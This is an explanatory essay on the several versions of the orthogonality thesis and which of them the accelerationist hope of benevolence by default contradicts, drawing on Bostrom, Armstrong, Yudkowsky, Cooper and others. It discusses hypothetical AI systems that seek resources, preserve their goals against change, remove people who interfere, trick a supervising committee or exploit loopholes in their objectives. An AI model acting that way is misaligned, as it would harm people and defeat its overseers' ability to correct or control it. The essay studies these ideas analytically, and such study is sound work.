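# Which versions of the orthogonality thesis accelerationist optimism must reject

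## What do the orthogonality thesis and accelerationist optimism claim?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its ultimate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it under that name in a 2012 paper on the motives of advanced AI. It has since become a standard premise in arguments that such systems could be dangerous. Accelerationist optimism is the view that people should build AI faster because the likely outcome is good. Many who hold this view expect very capable systems to treat people well without special effort to ensure it, and some also say that the orthogonality thesis is false.

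### Intelligence and final goals

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring something about. Its final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its instrumental goals are the things it wants because they help with something else. If someone saves money to buy a house, the money is an instrumental goal, and the house probably is too if they ultimately want a comfortable life. Saying that a machine "wants" a result means only that it selects actions by whether they lead to that result. It doesn't imply that the machine has feelings.

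The usual illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips exist as possible. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, lists it beside a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates digits of pi for ever. A paperclip maximiser might learn metallurgy, economics and human psychology, and become better at all of them than any person, but it would value them only for the paperclips they yield. Bostrom uses these examples to argue against imagining every mind as a human one. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring, as evolved creatures do, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like counting sand than one with anything like human values.

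The examples depend on a narrow sense of "intelligence". Bostrom uses it to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or good judgement about which ends are worth having. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post by the philosopher John Danaher, compares this with how economists use "rationality". Many philosophers would call a person irrational if they wanted above all to count every blade of grass in the world. An economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are consistent and whether they act on them. Bostrom's usage is close to the economist's, but he also requires an intelligent agent to be good at getting what it wants.

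Bostrom makes the same point with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday, to which he is indifferent. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational, because the man could still be a superb planner, which is enough to make him intelligent in the sense that matters here. Bostrom prefers this narrow sense because it is the one that helps predict what a system will do. A critic who includes wisdom or moral insight in the definition of intelligence is describing a different property, and may reach a different conclusion about how it relates to goals.

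### Bostrom's thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so a point on a graph can move along one without moving along the other.

The phrase "more or less" allows for a few exceptions that Bostrom grants. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can alter itself, will probably not stay intelligent for long. "In principle" means that the thesis is about logical possibility. Bostrom explains in a footnote that nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in this sense, but that this does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligent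 agent (one whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) whatever goal they liked, or a goal that respects human beings.

The thesis draws partly on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that belief alone does not move anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will fetch an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Bostrom can use this view to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and therefore want to do it. If Hume was right, the agent could make the discovery and remain unmoved. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them. It might also be built so differently from humans that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or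 desire.

Bostrom's second thesis in the same paper, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that cared only about the digits of pi would therefore have reason to gather computing power without limit and, if it could, to remove anyone who could interfere.

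Bostrom's worry about advanced AI comes from combining the two theses. He concludes that nobody can "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity. He writes that deliberate effort might produce a machine that values human welfare, but that a machine that values only pi would probably be technically easier to make.

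### Accelerationism

The critical theorist Benjamin Noys gave the word "accelerationism" its current use, applying it to writers who hoped to push capitalism's tendencies further instead of resisting them. The best known of these writers is the English philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group at the University of Warwick that mixed philosophy with fiction and computing. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes his central project as a decades-long study of capitalism, artificial intelligence and the limits of human agency. Land regards capitalism and machine intelligence as a single process that is escaping human control, and he does not promise that the result will be good for people. In 1994 he wrote, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", a line the journalist Matthew d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus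 of AI*.

Later movements kept the name "accelerationism" but dropped much of the philosophy. Vincent Lê's June 2026 essay *The No-Human Future* describes two groups of present-day accelerationists. One wants to destroy the existing order and build a white ethnostate in its place, and the other expects new technology to bring humanity close to paradise. Lê thinks both are wrong. Only the technological group's position depends on what intelligent machines will want.

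That group's best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates its public launch to a May 2022 tweet by Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous user whom *Forbes* later identified as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into the risks of AI. Verdon, writing as beff, presented e/acc in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as an application of physics. He argued that thermodynamics favours whatever captures and uses more energy, that intelligence and markets are both ways of doing so, and that people should help the process along. He credited Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The notes disclaim any particular loyalty to biological life and never mention the orthogonality thesis.

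Prominent investors adopted the label, including Marc Andreessen, who published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'* reports that Andreessen counts Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking. The movement never had a single view on safety. According to The New Atlantis, Verdon and his co-founder Bayeslord repeatedly said that they supported work on alignment, the task of making AI systems' goals fit human welfare. They objected to letting fear direct the technology.

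By 2026 e/acc had faded as a movement. *the slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, calls it "for the most part, dead", arguing that rapid AI progress had become ordinary and enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart. One commenter suggests that the philosophy faded because it had won. Its politics continued without the label. Andreessen is among the main funders of Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation. The committee began with more than $100 million, but its filings show no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 (Hashim and Irwin 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). In November's congressional elections, 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, many of them in safe seats, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First,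 a rival group that wants stricter oversight, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won.

The arguments in these campaigns are mostly about economics and geopolitics. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, sums up the beliefs behind Leading the Future: AI will bring abundance, regulation protects established firms and helps China, and one federal law should override state laws. A person could accept all of these claims and have no opinion about what goals a superintelligence would have.

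### Benevolence by default

The part of accelerationist optimism that concerns machines' goals is benevolence by default, the hope that superintelligent systems will treat people well without special effort to make them do so. Someone who expects alignment researchers to succeed may be just as optimistic about the future, but their optimism depends on that effort.

For policy a great deal hangs on whether this is true, because delay has a price. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure most of what kills them. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years, roughly what a person could expect who kept for ever the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the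 machine carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching it now beats never launching it, in expected years of life, whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Few people propose never building such a machine, so the more useful comparison is between launching now and launching later, after more work on safety. Here the size of the initial risk matters much more. If an average person has 40 years left and the yearly risk of death is constant, that person has about a 2.5% chance of dying in a given year. Suppose that launching today carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Waiting a year would raise the person's chance of death from 1% to 2.5%, even if the wait removed the whole launch risk. Now suppose that the risk today is 20% and a year of safety work would halve it. Waiting would then raise the person's chance of living to see the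 benefits from 80% to about 88%. Bostrom's fuller model has the same pattern. When the initial risk is low, the best policy in the model is to launch as soon as possible, with at most a couple of months' delay if safety research is moving exceptionally fast. At higher risks, the best policy is to wait longer, though usually less than ten years.

Benevolence by default means that the initial risk from the machines' own goals is low. If that is right, delay leads to many deaths and adds little safety, but if it is wrong, delay may still be the best option available.

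The calculation counts only people alive today and gives no weight to later generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little through a delay. Bostrom accepts this limitation. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered and that it is only one component of a sensible view. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom, who formulated the orthogonality thesis, does at least argue in the paper for moving fairly quickly, while treating catastrophic misalignment as a real possibility throughout.

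That is awkward for the usual framing of the debate, which treats the orthogonality thesis as decisive. Philosophical Disquisitions calls the thesis central to Bostrom's case that superintelligence could threaten human existence, and recommends proceeding "as if" it were true, given the stakes. Land, on the other side, has attacked it directly. Both camps seem to reason that if the thesis is true, a superintelligence could have any goal, so haste is reckless, and if it is false, intelligence will bring good values with it, so haste is safe.

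Bostrom's statement, though, is about possible agents, and the hope is about the agents that people will build. Ernest Vincent Wright published an English novel without the letter *e* in 1939, but that does not make such novels likely. In the same way, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could be possible even if every superintelligence that anyone ever builds is kind. Nor would refuting the thesis make haste safe, since a proof that no superintelligence could care only about paperclips would leave open many other goals that are just as bad for people.

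## What versions of the thesis are there, and which implies which?

People use "orthogonality thesis" for several claims, which differ mainly in which agents they cover. They range from "some possible agent wants only paperclips", which is true if there is a single example among all possible minds, to "most superintelligent systems will want something harmful", which is true only if a majority of the real ones do. Intermediate versions concern what a builder could make and how much extra effort an unusual goal would take.

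### The possibility version

The possibility version is the one that Bostrom stated in 2012. With its quantifiers written out, it is the claim that

for almost every level of intelligence and almost every final goal, there is some possible agent that has both.

The thesis requires only one possible agent for each pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal. That agent doesn't have to be common or cheap to build, and Bostrom allows in a footnote that nobody may know how to build it.

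The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as minds with too little memory and minds that want to be stupid. Bostrom also mentions that an agent only really has a goal if the goal is tied into how it makes decisions, which may take processing power and perhaps some intelligence. In 2012 he called these constraints "weak", but he dropped the adjective in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the blog post *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out. The post objects that vast ranges of possible goals still cannot be combined with vast ranges of intelligence. This is right as a matter of counting, because a mind of any fixed size can hold goals only up to a certain length, and infinitely many goals are longer. But the goals people argue about, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, are short enough for any superintelligence to hold.

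Under the possibility version, people can also predict what goals particular systems will have. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence built by competent designers will probably have the goal they meant to give it, and that a digital copy of a human brain might keep the original's motives. Neither prediction would make sense if the thesis meant that intelligent systems have random goals.

### Armstrong's constructibility version

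Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* shifts the thesis from which agents could exist to which agents people could build. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals change whenever the agent becomes more intelligent. His example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself (roughly, a mathematical sentence that the more intelligent version cannot prove). He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. He also doesn't claim that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary freely as it develops. Since a clever agent can always be made stupider, he only needs to show that highly intelligent agents can have almost any of the remaining goals.

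Armstrong argues for this in three steps. The first uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal reward-seeking agent that no real computer could run. AIXI works equally well with any reward signal, and one can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, so AIXI could pursue almost any goal. The second step extends this to physically possible machines. Armstrong imagines asking an agent like AIXI to design a machine that would achieve some goal in our universe. If the agent would succeed, the machine is possible, even though the agent is not. The third step considers someone who denies that such a machine is possible for a particular goal. They have to say that a highly motivated human society, with a million years and enormous resources, could never design an efficient agent with that goal, which Armstrong finds incredible. The argument doesn't quite prove that the machine is possible,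 because a critic can answer that the ideal designer would fail too, but it shows how much the critic has to believe.

The second step concerns AI about as capable as a person. Some designs have a separate utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, and a programmer could replace one formula with another. For designs without one, Armstrong starts from the goals humans already have, which range from those of saints to those of serial killers. He thinks that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can probably build it with any goal that some human has had. To extend the range, he argues that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't make them less able. A programmer could build the same kind of threat into an AI, with a simple component that measures progress towards a goal and punishes the rest of the program when there isn't any.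 The whole system would then pursue that goal.

The third step, to superintelligence, is the one that Armstrong considers most open to attack. People would reach superintelligence through some process, perhaps a series of self-improvements, and the process might not be able to produce every goal. He separates two ways in which this could happen:

- **Incompleteness:** there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have.
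- **Convergence:** all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals.

Incompleteness would be enough to refute his thesis, but he observes that critics usually argue for convergence. He replies that designers want their machine to keep the goal they gave it, so convergence would have to happen every time, even when the designers knew about it and were trying to prevent it.

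Armstrong also considers an oracle, a superintelligence that does nothing except answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a human-level AI whose goal is to maximise paperclips. The AI asks the oracle what would result from each action it could take, then chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. The pair is a superintelligent paperclip maximiser, so anyone who thinks such a maximiser cannot be built must also think that oracles cannot be built. Armstrong gives a similar but weaker argument in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence and keeps it working towards their goal. He admits that this argument fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

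The claim that these steps support is the constructibility version:

for almost every final goal, anyone who could build a superintelligence could build one with that goal.

For the systems that people could build, Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what their goals could be. He doesn't claim to have proved that they could have any goal. In an earlier draft, posted online as *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that people could build human-level AI "with any goal", but the published paper has "an extremely broad spectrum of goals". He also grants that his reply to convergence works less well against incompleteness, because it is more plausible that a few kinds of goal are out of reach than that nearly all of them are.

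He also does not use the argument to forecast what people will build. He writes that the first advanced AIs will come from specific teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. The thesis is useful to those teams mainly as a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

### Yudkowsky's weak and strong versions

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky divided the thesis differently in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the explainer website Arbital. Both of his versions are about tractable goals, meaning it is feasible to work out which actions would achieve them. Making paperclips is a tractable goal, but making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is not, because it is contradictory.

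The weak version is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. This is nearly the same as Bostrom's possibility version, but with slightly different exceptions. The strong version adds that the agent need not be unusually complicated, inefficient or defective, and that any difficulty it faces comes from the goal itself.

In Yudkowsky's test, the strong version is true only if an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as an equally resourced agent that does it for money. To illustrate the paid agent, he imagines powerful aliens offering humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble looking for the cheapest sources of metal, building factories, doing research that might help later, and remembering to eat.

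The agent that wants paperclips might fail the test if it could go on wanting them only because it was unable to think clearly about its own goals. Perhaps any sufficiently thoughtful mind would notice that paperclips are pointless. The same inability might make the agent a poor planner. The paid agent could admit that paperclips are pointless and still make them. It would then do better than the agent that wanted them, and the strong version would be false. The weak version would still be true, since a somewhat handicapped paperclip maximiser would exist.

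Difficulty in keeping a goal would count against the strong version for the same reason. An agent that wants paperclips has to keep wanting them while it learns more and redesigns itself. The paid agent also has to keep a goal, namely whatever it wants the money for, so the comparison matters only if some goals are harder to keep than others. Yudkowsky would count it as evidence against the thesis if agents found it especially hard to ensure that they, or successors they design, would go on pursuing any goal except kindness to all thinking beings. He therefore counts only the search for effective actions in the outside world as part of a goal's own difficulty. If he also counted the work of keeping the goal, no discovery about unstable goals could refute the strong version, which he intends to be refutable by evidence. The strong version therefore includes the goal-stability claim, that an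 agent can keep its final goal as it grows more intelligent and changes itself.

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, restates the strong version in terms of the length of computer programs. In *the obliqueness thesis* she interprets it as implying roughly that

*L*(agent) ≈ *L*(intelligence) + *L*(goal) + a constant,

where *L* is the amount of code needed. The formula fails if a goal can reuse parts of the mind that holds it. A mind that already thinks in terms of certain mathematical structures, for instance, could express a goal about those structures in very little extra code. Taylor thinks that this sort of overlap is common, and she rejects the strong version partly for that reason. She also rejects the opposite view, that all goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases.

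It is less clear how close to equal the two agents must be. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky suggested that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any other agent with the same resources, and have practically the same technology. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, that the gap should shrink towards zero as systems become more sophisticated. Even if 50% efficiency was enough, he thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high, though he would then call the thesis very likely. He worried, among other things, that a large mind might have to work constantly to stop some of its internal processes from spreading at the expense of its overall goal. Systems whose only goal was to expand their own influence might have less of this work to do.

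Christiano also estimated the effect of a small handicap by imagining two projects racing to take over the world, with productivity that varies by chance, typically by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% disadvantage would still win about 48% of the time. He called a loss of that size regrettable but far from catastrophic. He thought that if the thesis failed, human values were much more likely than paperclips to be the difficult goal.

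Some arguments support only the weak version. A million bits can encode 2^1,000,000 possible minds, so a claim that at least one of them has some property has many chances to be true. Yudkowsky admits that this argument works just as well for a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5. Such a mind may exist, but it would probably be bad at engineering. He relies on other arguments to show that wanting paperclips isn't a similar handicap. One is that a paperclip maximiser would have as much reason as anyone else to do good science.

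Neither version requires that every design can take every goal. AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can have goals only about its own inputs, and would be hard to adapt to pursue real diamonds. *orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post discussing the work of a writer named Beren, argues that a fully general agent needs far more resources than a specialised one, which can ignore everything that doesn't affect its goal. This may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will build one machine that can pursue any goal equally well. It doesn't refute the strong version, which requires only that each goal have some efficient design of its own.

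### Claims about the systems people build

The independence version is about real systems. Among the systems actually built, it holds, knowing how intelligent one is tells almost nothing about its final goals. In the notation of probability,

*P*(goal | intelligence) ≈ *P*(goal).

Neither Bostrom's paper nor Armstrong's argues for the independence version. The two claims are easy to confuse, and Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, blames the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". For example, calebp, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the thesis by saying that intelligence and motivation "are not dependent on each other", and in the next sentence says that very intelligent agents with bad goals are possible. The second statement is Bostrom's thesis, but the first sounds like the independence version.

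Taylor's formula shows what it would take to get from the strong version to independence. Suppose that minds came into existence at random, and that each extra bit of code made a mind half as likely. If the formula held exactly, the probability of a mind with a given level of intelligence and a given goal would be proportional to

2^(−*L*(intelligence)) × 2^(−*L*(goal)).

Intelligence and goal appear in separate factors, so knowing how intelligent a mind is would not help predict its goal. But companies choose what to train and test it before they sell it, rather than picking programs at random. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this distinction in the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*. He accepts something like independence across the space of all possible intelligent algorithms, but thinks it much less likely that human programmers will produce an AI with a randomly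 selected goal. He is still pessimistic about advanced AI.

The default-misalignment claim is that most superintelligent systems built without special effort would not be benevolent. It is a forecast, although people often treat it as the content of the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind to the economist Bryan Caplan. His premises included orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility that AI would gain abilities very quickly. He concluded that advanced AI is not automatically nice and "by default does things we regard as harmful". The argument needs the other premises because orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible, which doesn't establish what usually happens.

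### What follows from what

The table gives the main implications between these claims. Where one claim does not imply another, the last column describes a hypothetical situation in which the first is true and the second is false.

| If this is true | does this follow? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version | Weak version: yes | An agent that pursues the goal efficiently is an agent that pursues it. |
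| Strong version | Goal-stability claim: yes | Special trouble in keeping a tractable goal would be an extra difficulty, which the strong version rules out. |
| Weak version | Strong version: no | A paperclip maximiser is possible, but it needs twice the computing power of a paid paperclip maker. |
| Constructibility version | Possibility version: yes, if someone can build a superintelligence | Whatever a builder can make is possible, and the builder can also make a less intelligent copy. |
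| Possibility version | Constructibility version: no | Many kinds of mind are possible, but every training method available to humans produces a system that cares only about its own reward signal. |
| Strong version | Constructibility version: no | An efficient paperclip maximiser is possible, but no search that humans can carry out ever finds the design. |
| Constructibility version | Strong version: no | Builders can give a machine any goal, but some goals always make it slower. |
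| Strong or constructibility version | Independence version: no | Companies could choose any goals, but they give their most intelligent systems the goal of curing diseases and their simpler ones the goal of selling things. |
| Independence version | Possibility version: no | Every system wants the same thing, however intelligent it is, because no other goal is possible. |
| Possibility or constructibility version | Default-misalignment claim: no | Harmful superintelligences are possible and any builder could make one, but ordinary training nearly always produces a kind one. |
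| Independence version | Default-misalignment claim: no | Nine in ten systems are benevolent at every level of intelligence. |
| Default-misalignment claim | Independence version: no | Simple systems have harmless goals, and every superintelligent one wants only to expand. |
| Default-misalignment claim | Possibility version: no | Every superintelligence wants only to expand, because no other goal is possible for one. |

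The independence version gives no information about how many systems are benevolent, so it is not a pessimistic claim, though it may look like one. To infer misalignment from independence, one also has to assume something about how goals are distributed. If there were a thousand possible goals, all equally likely, and only one were good for people, then 999 systems in a thousand would be misaligned. That conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that the goals are equally likely, which the orthogonality thesis does not supply.

 

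A commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, argues that people could in principle give cars any goals, but that this is almost no evidence about which goals real cars will have.

The table also helps with informal statements, which may contradict different versions depending on how strictly we read them. In a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the AI researcher Craig Kaplan said, "The smarter an intelligent entity becomes, the more thoughtful it is." If he meant that the systems people will build tend to follow this pattern, and that being thoughtful includes having better goals, he was denying the independence version. He was denying the possibility version only if he meant that there could be no exceptions.

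### Other meanings of "weak" and "strong"

The debate with Kaplan had a segment on "weak" and "strong" orthogonality, but these terms have no fixed meaning. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, use them to distinguish claims about an agent's environment. Their weak thesis is that for almost any pairing of intelligence and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Their strong thesis is that the two are compatible in any environment. Their counterexamples involve an AI that changes its own goals to influence other powerful agents, and they state that these count only against the strong thesis.

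This distinction differs from Yudkowsky's. If an agent could keep a strange goal in every environment but always needed twice as much computing power as its rivals, the strong thesis of Miller and colleagues could be true while Yudkowsky's was false.

Armstrong uses "strong" in passing for the claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal, which is close to what Yudkowsky calls weak. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts "logical orthogonality", the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among possible minds. It rejects "empirical orthogonality", the claim that arbitrary simple goals would plausibly survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. The "strong" orthogonality in its title is mostly this empirical claim. A reader who saw only the titles of these works could easily think they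 all attacked the same claim.

### The charge of equivocation

Cooper accuses defenders of the thesis of taking advantage of this confusion, though not necessarily on purpose, by using a "motte and bailey" argument. A person who argues this way makes a bold claim (the bailey), retreats to a modest one (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the bold one afterwards.

Cooper distinguishes the modest claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible from two bolder ones. The more moderate of these is that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, which Cooper considers plausible but in need of its own evidence. The more extreme is that intelligence and motivation have almost no relationship, so alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed. Cooper objects that arguments for the modest claim give almost no support to either bolder one, and that confusing the claims may have led people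 to prioritize AI risk too highly.

Cooper thinks the original papers accidentally encouraged the mistake. One example is Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint". Cooper takes it to mean that few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible, but thinks many readers would take it to mean that all pairings are about equally likely. Byrnes replied that anyone who reads it that way has misunderstood the word "constraint". Cooper answered that the misunderstanding still matters if it affects people's decisions.

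Cooper ran two small polls to find out how common the misunderstanding was. In one, 14 of 16 respondents said that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The results conflict, and both polls had problems. Someone suggested that respondents to the first might have understood "no relationship" to mean that neither logically implies the other. Early in the second, someone commented that the statistical reading was clearly false, which may have put people off choosing it. Cooper guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew of the thesis understood it as the independence version, and a narrower range would be hard to justify with so few respondents.

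Cooper also found examples in the work of prominent writers. The clearest comes from Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. He asked why anyone should believe, without a specific reason, that AI developers will hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities. The question makes sense only if the developers are choosing more or less at random, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply.

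Most of the defenders who replied agreed with Cooper about the logic. Byrnes said that the modest claim is the real orthogonality thesis, and that showing alignment is difficult requires further arguments, such as instrumental convergence or the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once a system optimises for it. He doubted that many experts had ever argued from orthogonality alone. Another commenter offered Yudkowsky's argument to Caplan as an example, but hadn't seen the part where Yudkowsky went on to say that there were further reasons why the problem might be hard.

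Cooper replied that the concern had always been about the much larger number of non-experts who decide where to donate or what career to pursue after hearing a simplified version. Two readers gave themselves as examples. One had believed until then that the thesis was the main reason researchers worry about AI. The other had never thought about the difference between there being no known law that connects intelligence with motivation and there being almost no correlation between the two. So at least some people had made the mistake, but the comments and polls can't show how many.

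Other defenders said they use the thesis only to answer people who assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be good. One critic objected that nobody sensible has ever thought an unfriendly AI logically impossible. Armstrong disagrees, calling the view that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally "a surprisingly common one" and citing published work that takes it seriously. A commenter named Greg replied instead that many people expect alignment to happen "by default". That is probably true, but most of them presumably mean that a good outcome is likely, and showing that a bad one is possible doesn't refute them.

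## Which version does the hope of benevolence by default contradict?

Benevolence by default is a forecast, so the clearest way to state it is as a probability:

*P*(benevolent | superintelligent, built without special effort) is high.

The bar means "given that", and "high" means that nearly all such systems would treat people well.

The hope of benevolence by default is consistent with the possibility, weak, strong and constructibility versions, because none of them is about which agents people will build. Efficient designs for superintelligences with every sort of goal could be available to any builder, and every superintelligence people build could still be kind. Arbital states explicitly that the thesis leaves open whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maximiser or a nice AI.

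Yudkowsky thinks the thesis matters because it supports two claims. The first is that people can build a nice AI. The second is that they can fail, and that an AI with the wrong goals will not automatically decide to be nice. An optimist needs the first claim and can accept the second if such failures are rare.

The hope is even consistent with the independence version. If 95 of every 100 systems are benevolent at every level of capability, you can't infer anything about a system's goals from its intelligence, and a superintelligent one is still very likely to be kind. Some optimists may want the independence version to be true. If they argue that superintelligent chatbots will be friendly because today's are, they assume that the proportion of friendly systems doesn't fall as intelligence rises.

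Refuting the independence version would not establish the hope either. If 1% of simple systems and 20% of superintelligent ones were benevolent, intelligence would strongly predict benevolence, but four out of five superintelligent systems would still lack it.

Only the default-misalignment claim contradicts the hope directly, because it is about the same probability and puts it below a half. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* gives a particularly bleak version of this forecast, in which the outcomes an AI cares about will by default "not include anything good", such as love, art or fun. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares similarly expect that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), which summarizes their 2025 book.

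The hope and the default-misalignment claim cannot both be true, but both could be false. For example, if each superintelligence had a 60% chance of being benevolent, most would be benevolent, but few people would want to risk the world on those odds.

The required probability depends on what people stand to gain and lose. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, which compared launching a superintelligence now with never launching one, a risk of up to about 97% was acceptable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a similar comparison using an economic model in which a misaligned AI kills everyone at once and an aligned one brings very rapid growth. Under one set of assumptions, a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept a misalignment risk of at most about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000.

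Benevolence also comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that a system which cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned on the usual definitions. He would not be surprised if many systems had such flaws. But to take over the world, a system would have to care so little about people that it was willing to disempower them permanently to achieve its goals. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He therefore argues that catastrophic misalignment needs a separate argument, and that the leading ones fail.

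Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, are more worried. They think that developers have strong incentives to build systems with goals that have no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure. Extreme power would help a system achieve such a goal, and a machine far more capable than people could probably gain that power easily. The disagreement is partly about whether such a machine would have other values that hold it back, as Thorstad's hold him back from the bank. If it would, an optimist can accept that most AI systems will have slightly wrong goals and still expect them to treat people well.

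Evidence about how AI systems are likely to behave doesn't refute the possibility version, which allows for capable systems with good goals, but some critics treat it as a refutation of the thesis. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models on situations from science fiction, found that a model understood the ethics of the paperclip scenario and took this as a challenge to the thesis. A steady rise in good behaviour with capability would count against the independence version, though even then, a model could understand what people want without wanting it too.

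*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" on the grounds that they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. But the scenarios require only one intelligent machine that lacks good values. They may well be unrealistic, though that is a judgement about likelihood, and it could be correct even if Bostrom's thesis is true.

### Three strengths of the hope

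People who expect superintelligence to be benevolent may mean any of these:

- Every superintelligence must be benevolent.
- Intelligence makes benevolence likelier.
- The systems that people build will probably be benevolent, for whatever reason.

Someone who thinks that every superintelligence must be benevolent has to reject the possibility version and hold that no superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, whoever designed it and however long they took. They must also reject the weak and strong versions, along with the constructibility version if anyone can build a superintelligence at all. Their view offers complete reassurance, but a single possible counterexample would refute it. Someone who held instead that harmful superintelligences are possible in principle, but that no human method could produce one, would need to reject only the constructibility version.

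The claim that intelligence makes benevolence more likely contradicts the independence version, though it allows for any number of intelligent agents that aren't benevolent. On its own, the claim doesn't justify much optimism, because the probability of benevolence can rise a lot and still be low.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that misalignment becomes both more likely and more severe as AI systems become more capable. It attributes this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. In a story that the paper describes as apocryphal, a factory with a quota for the number of nails produced a huge number of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changed to weight, it produced enormous useless ones. A less capable optimiser might have made ordinary nails because it would not have found the loophole. If AI systems behave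 like this, the independence version is false because greater capability makes misalignment worse. An optimist who attacks that version therefore has to show that greater capability makes AI systems more benevolent.

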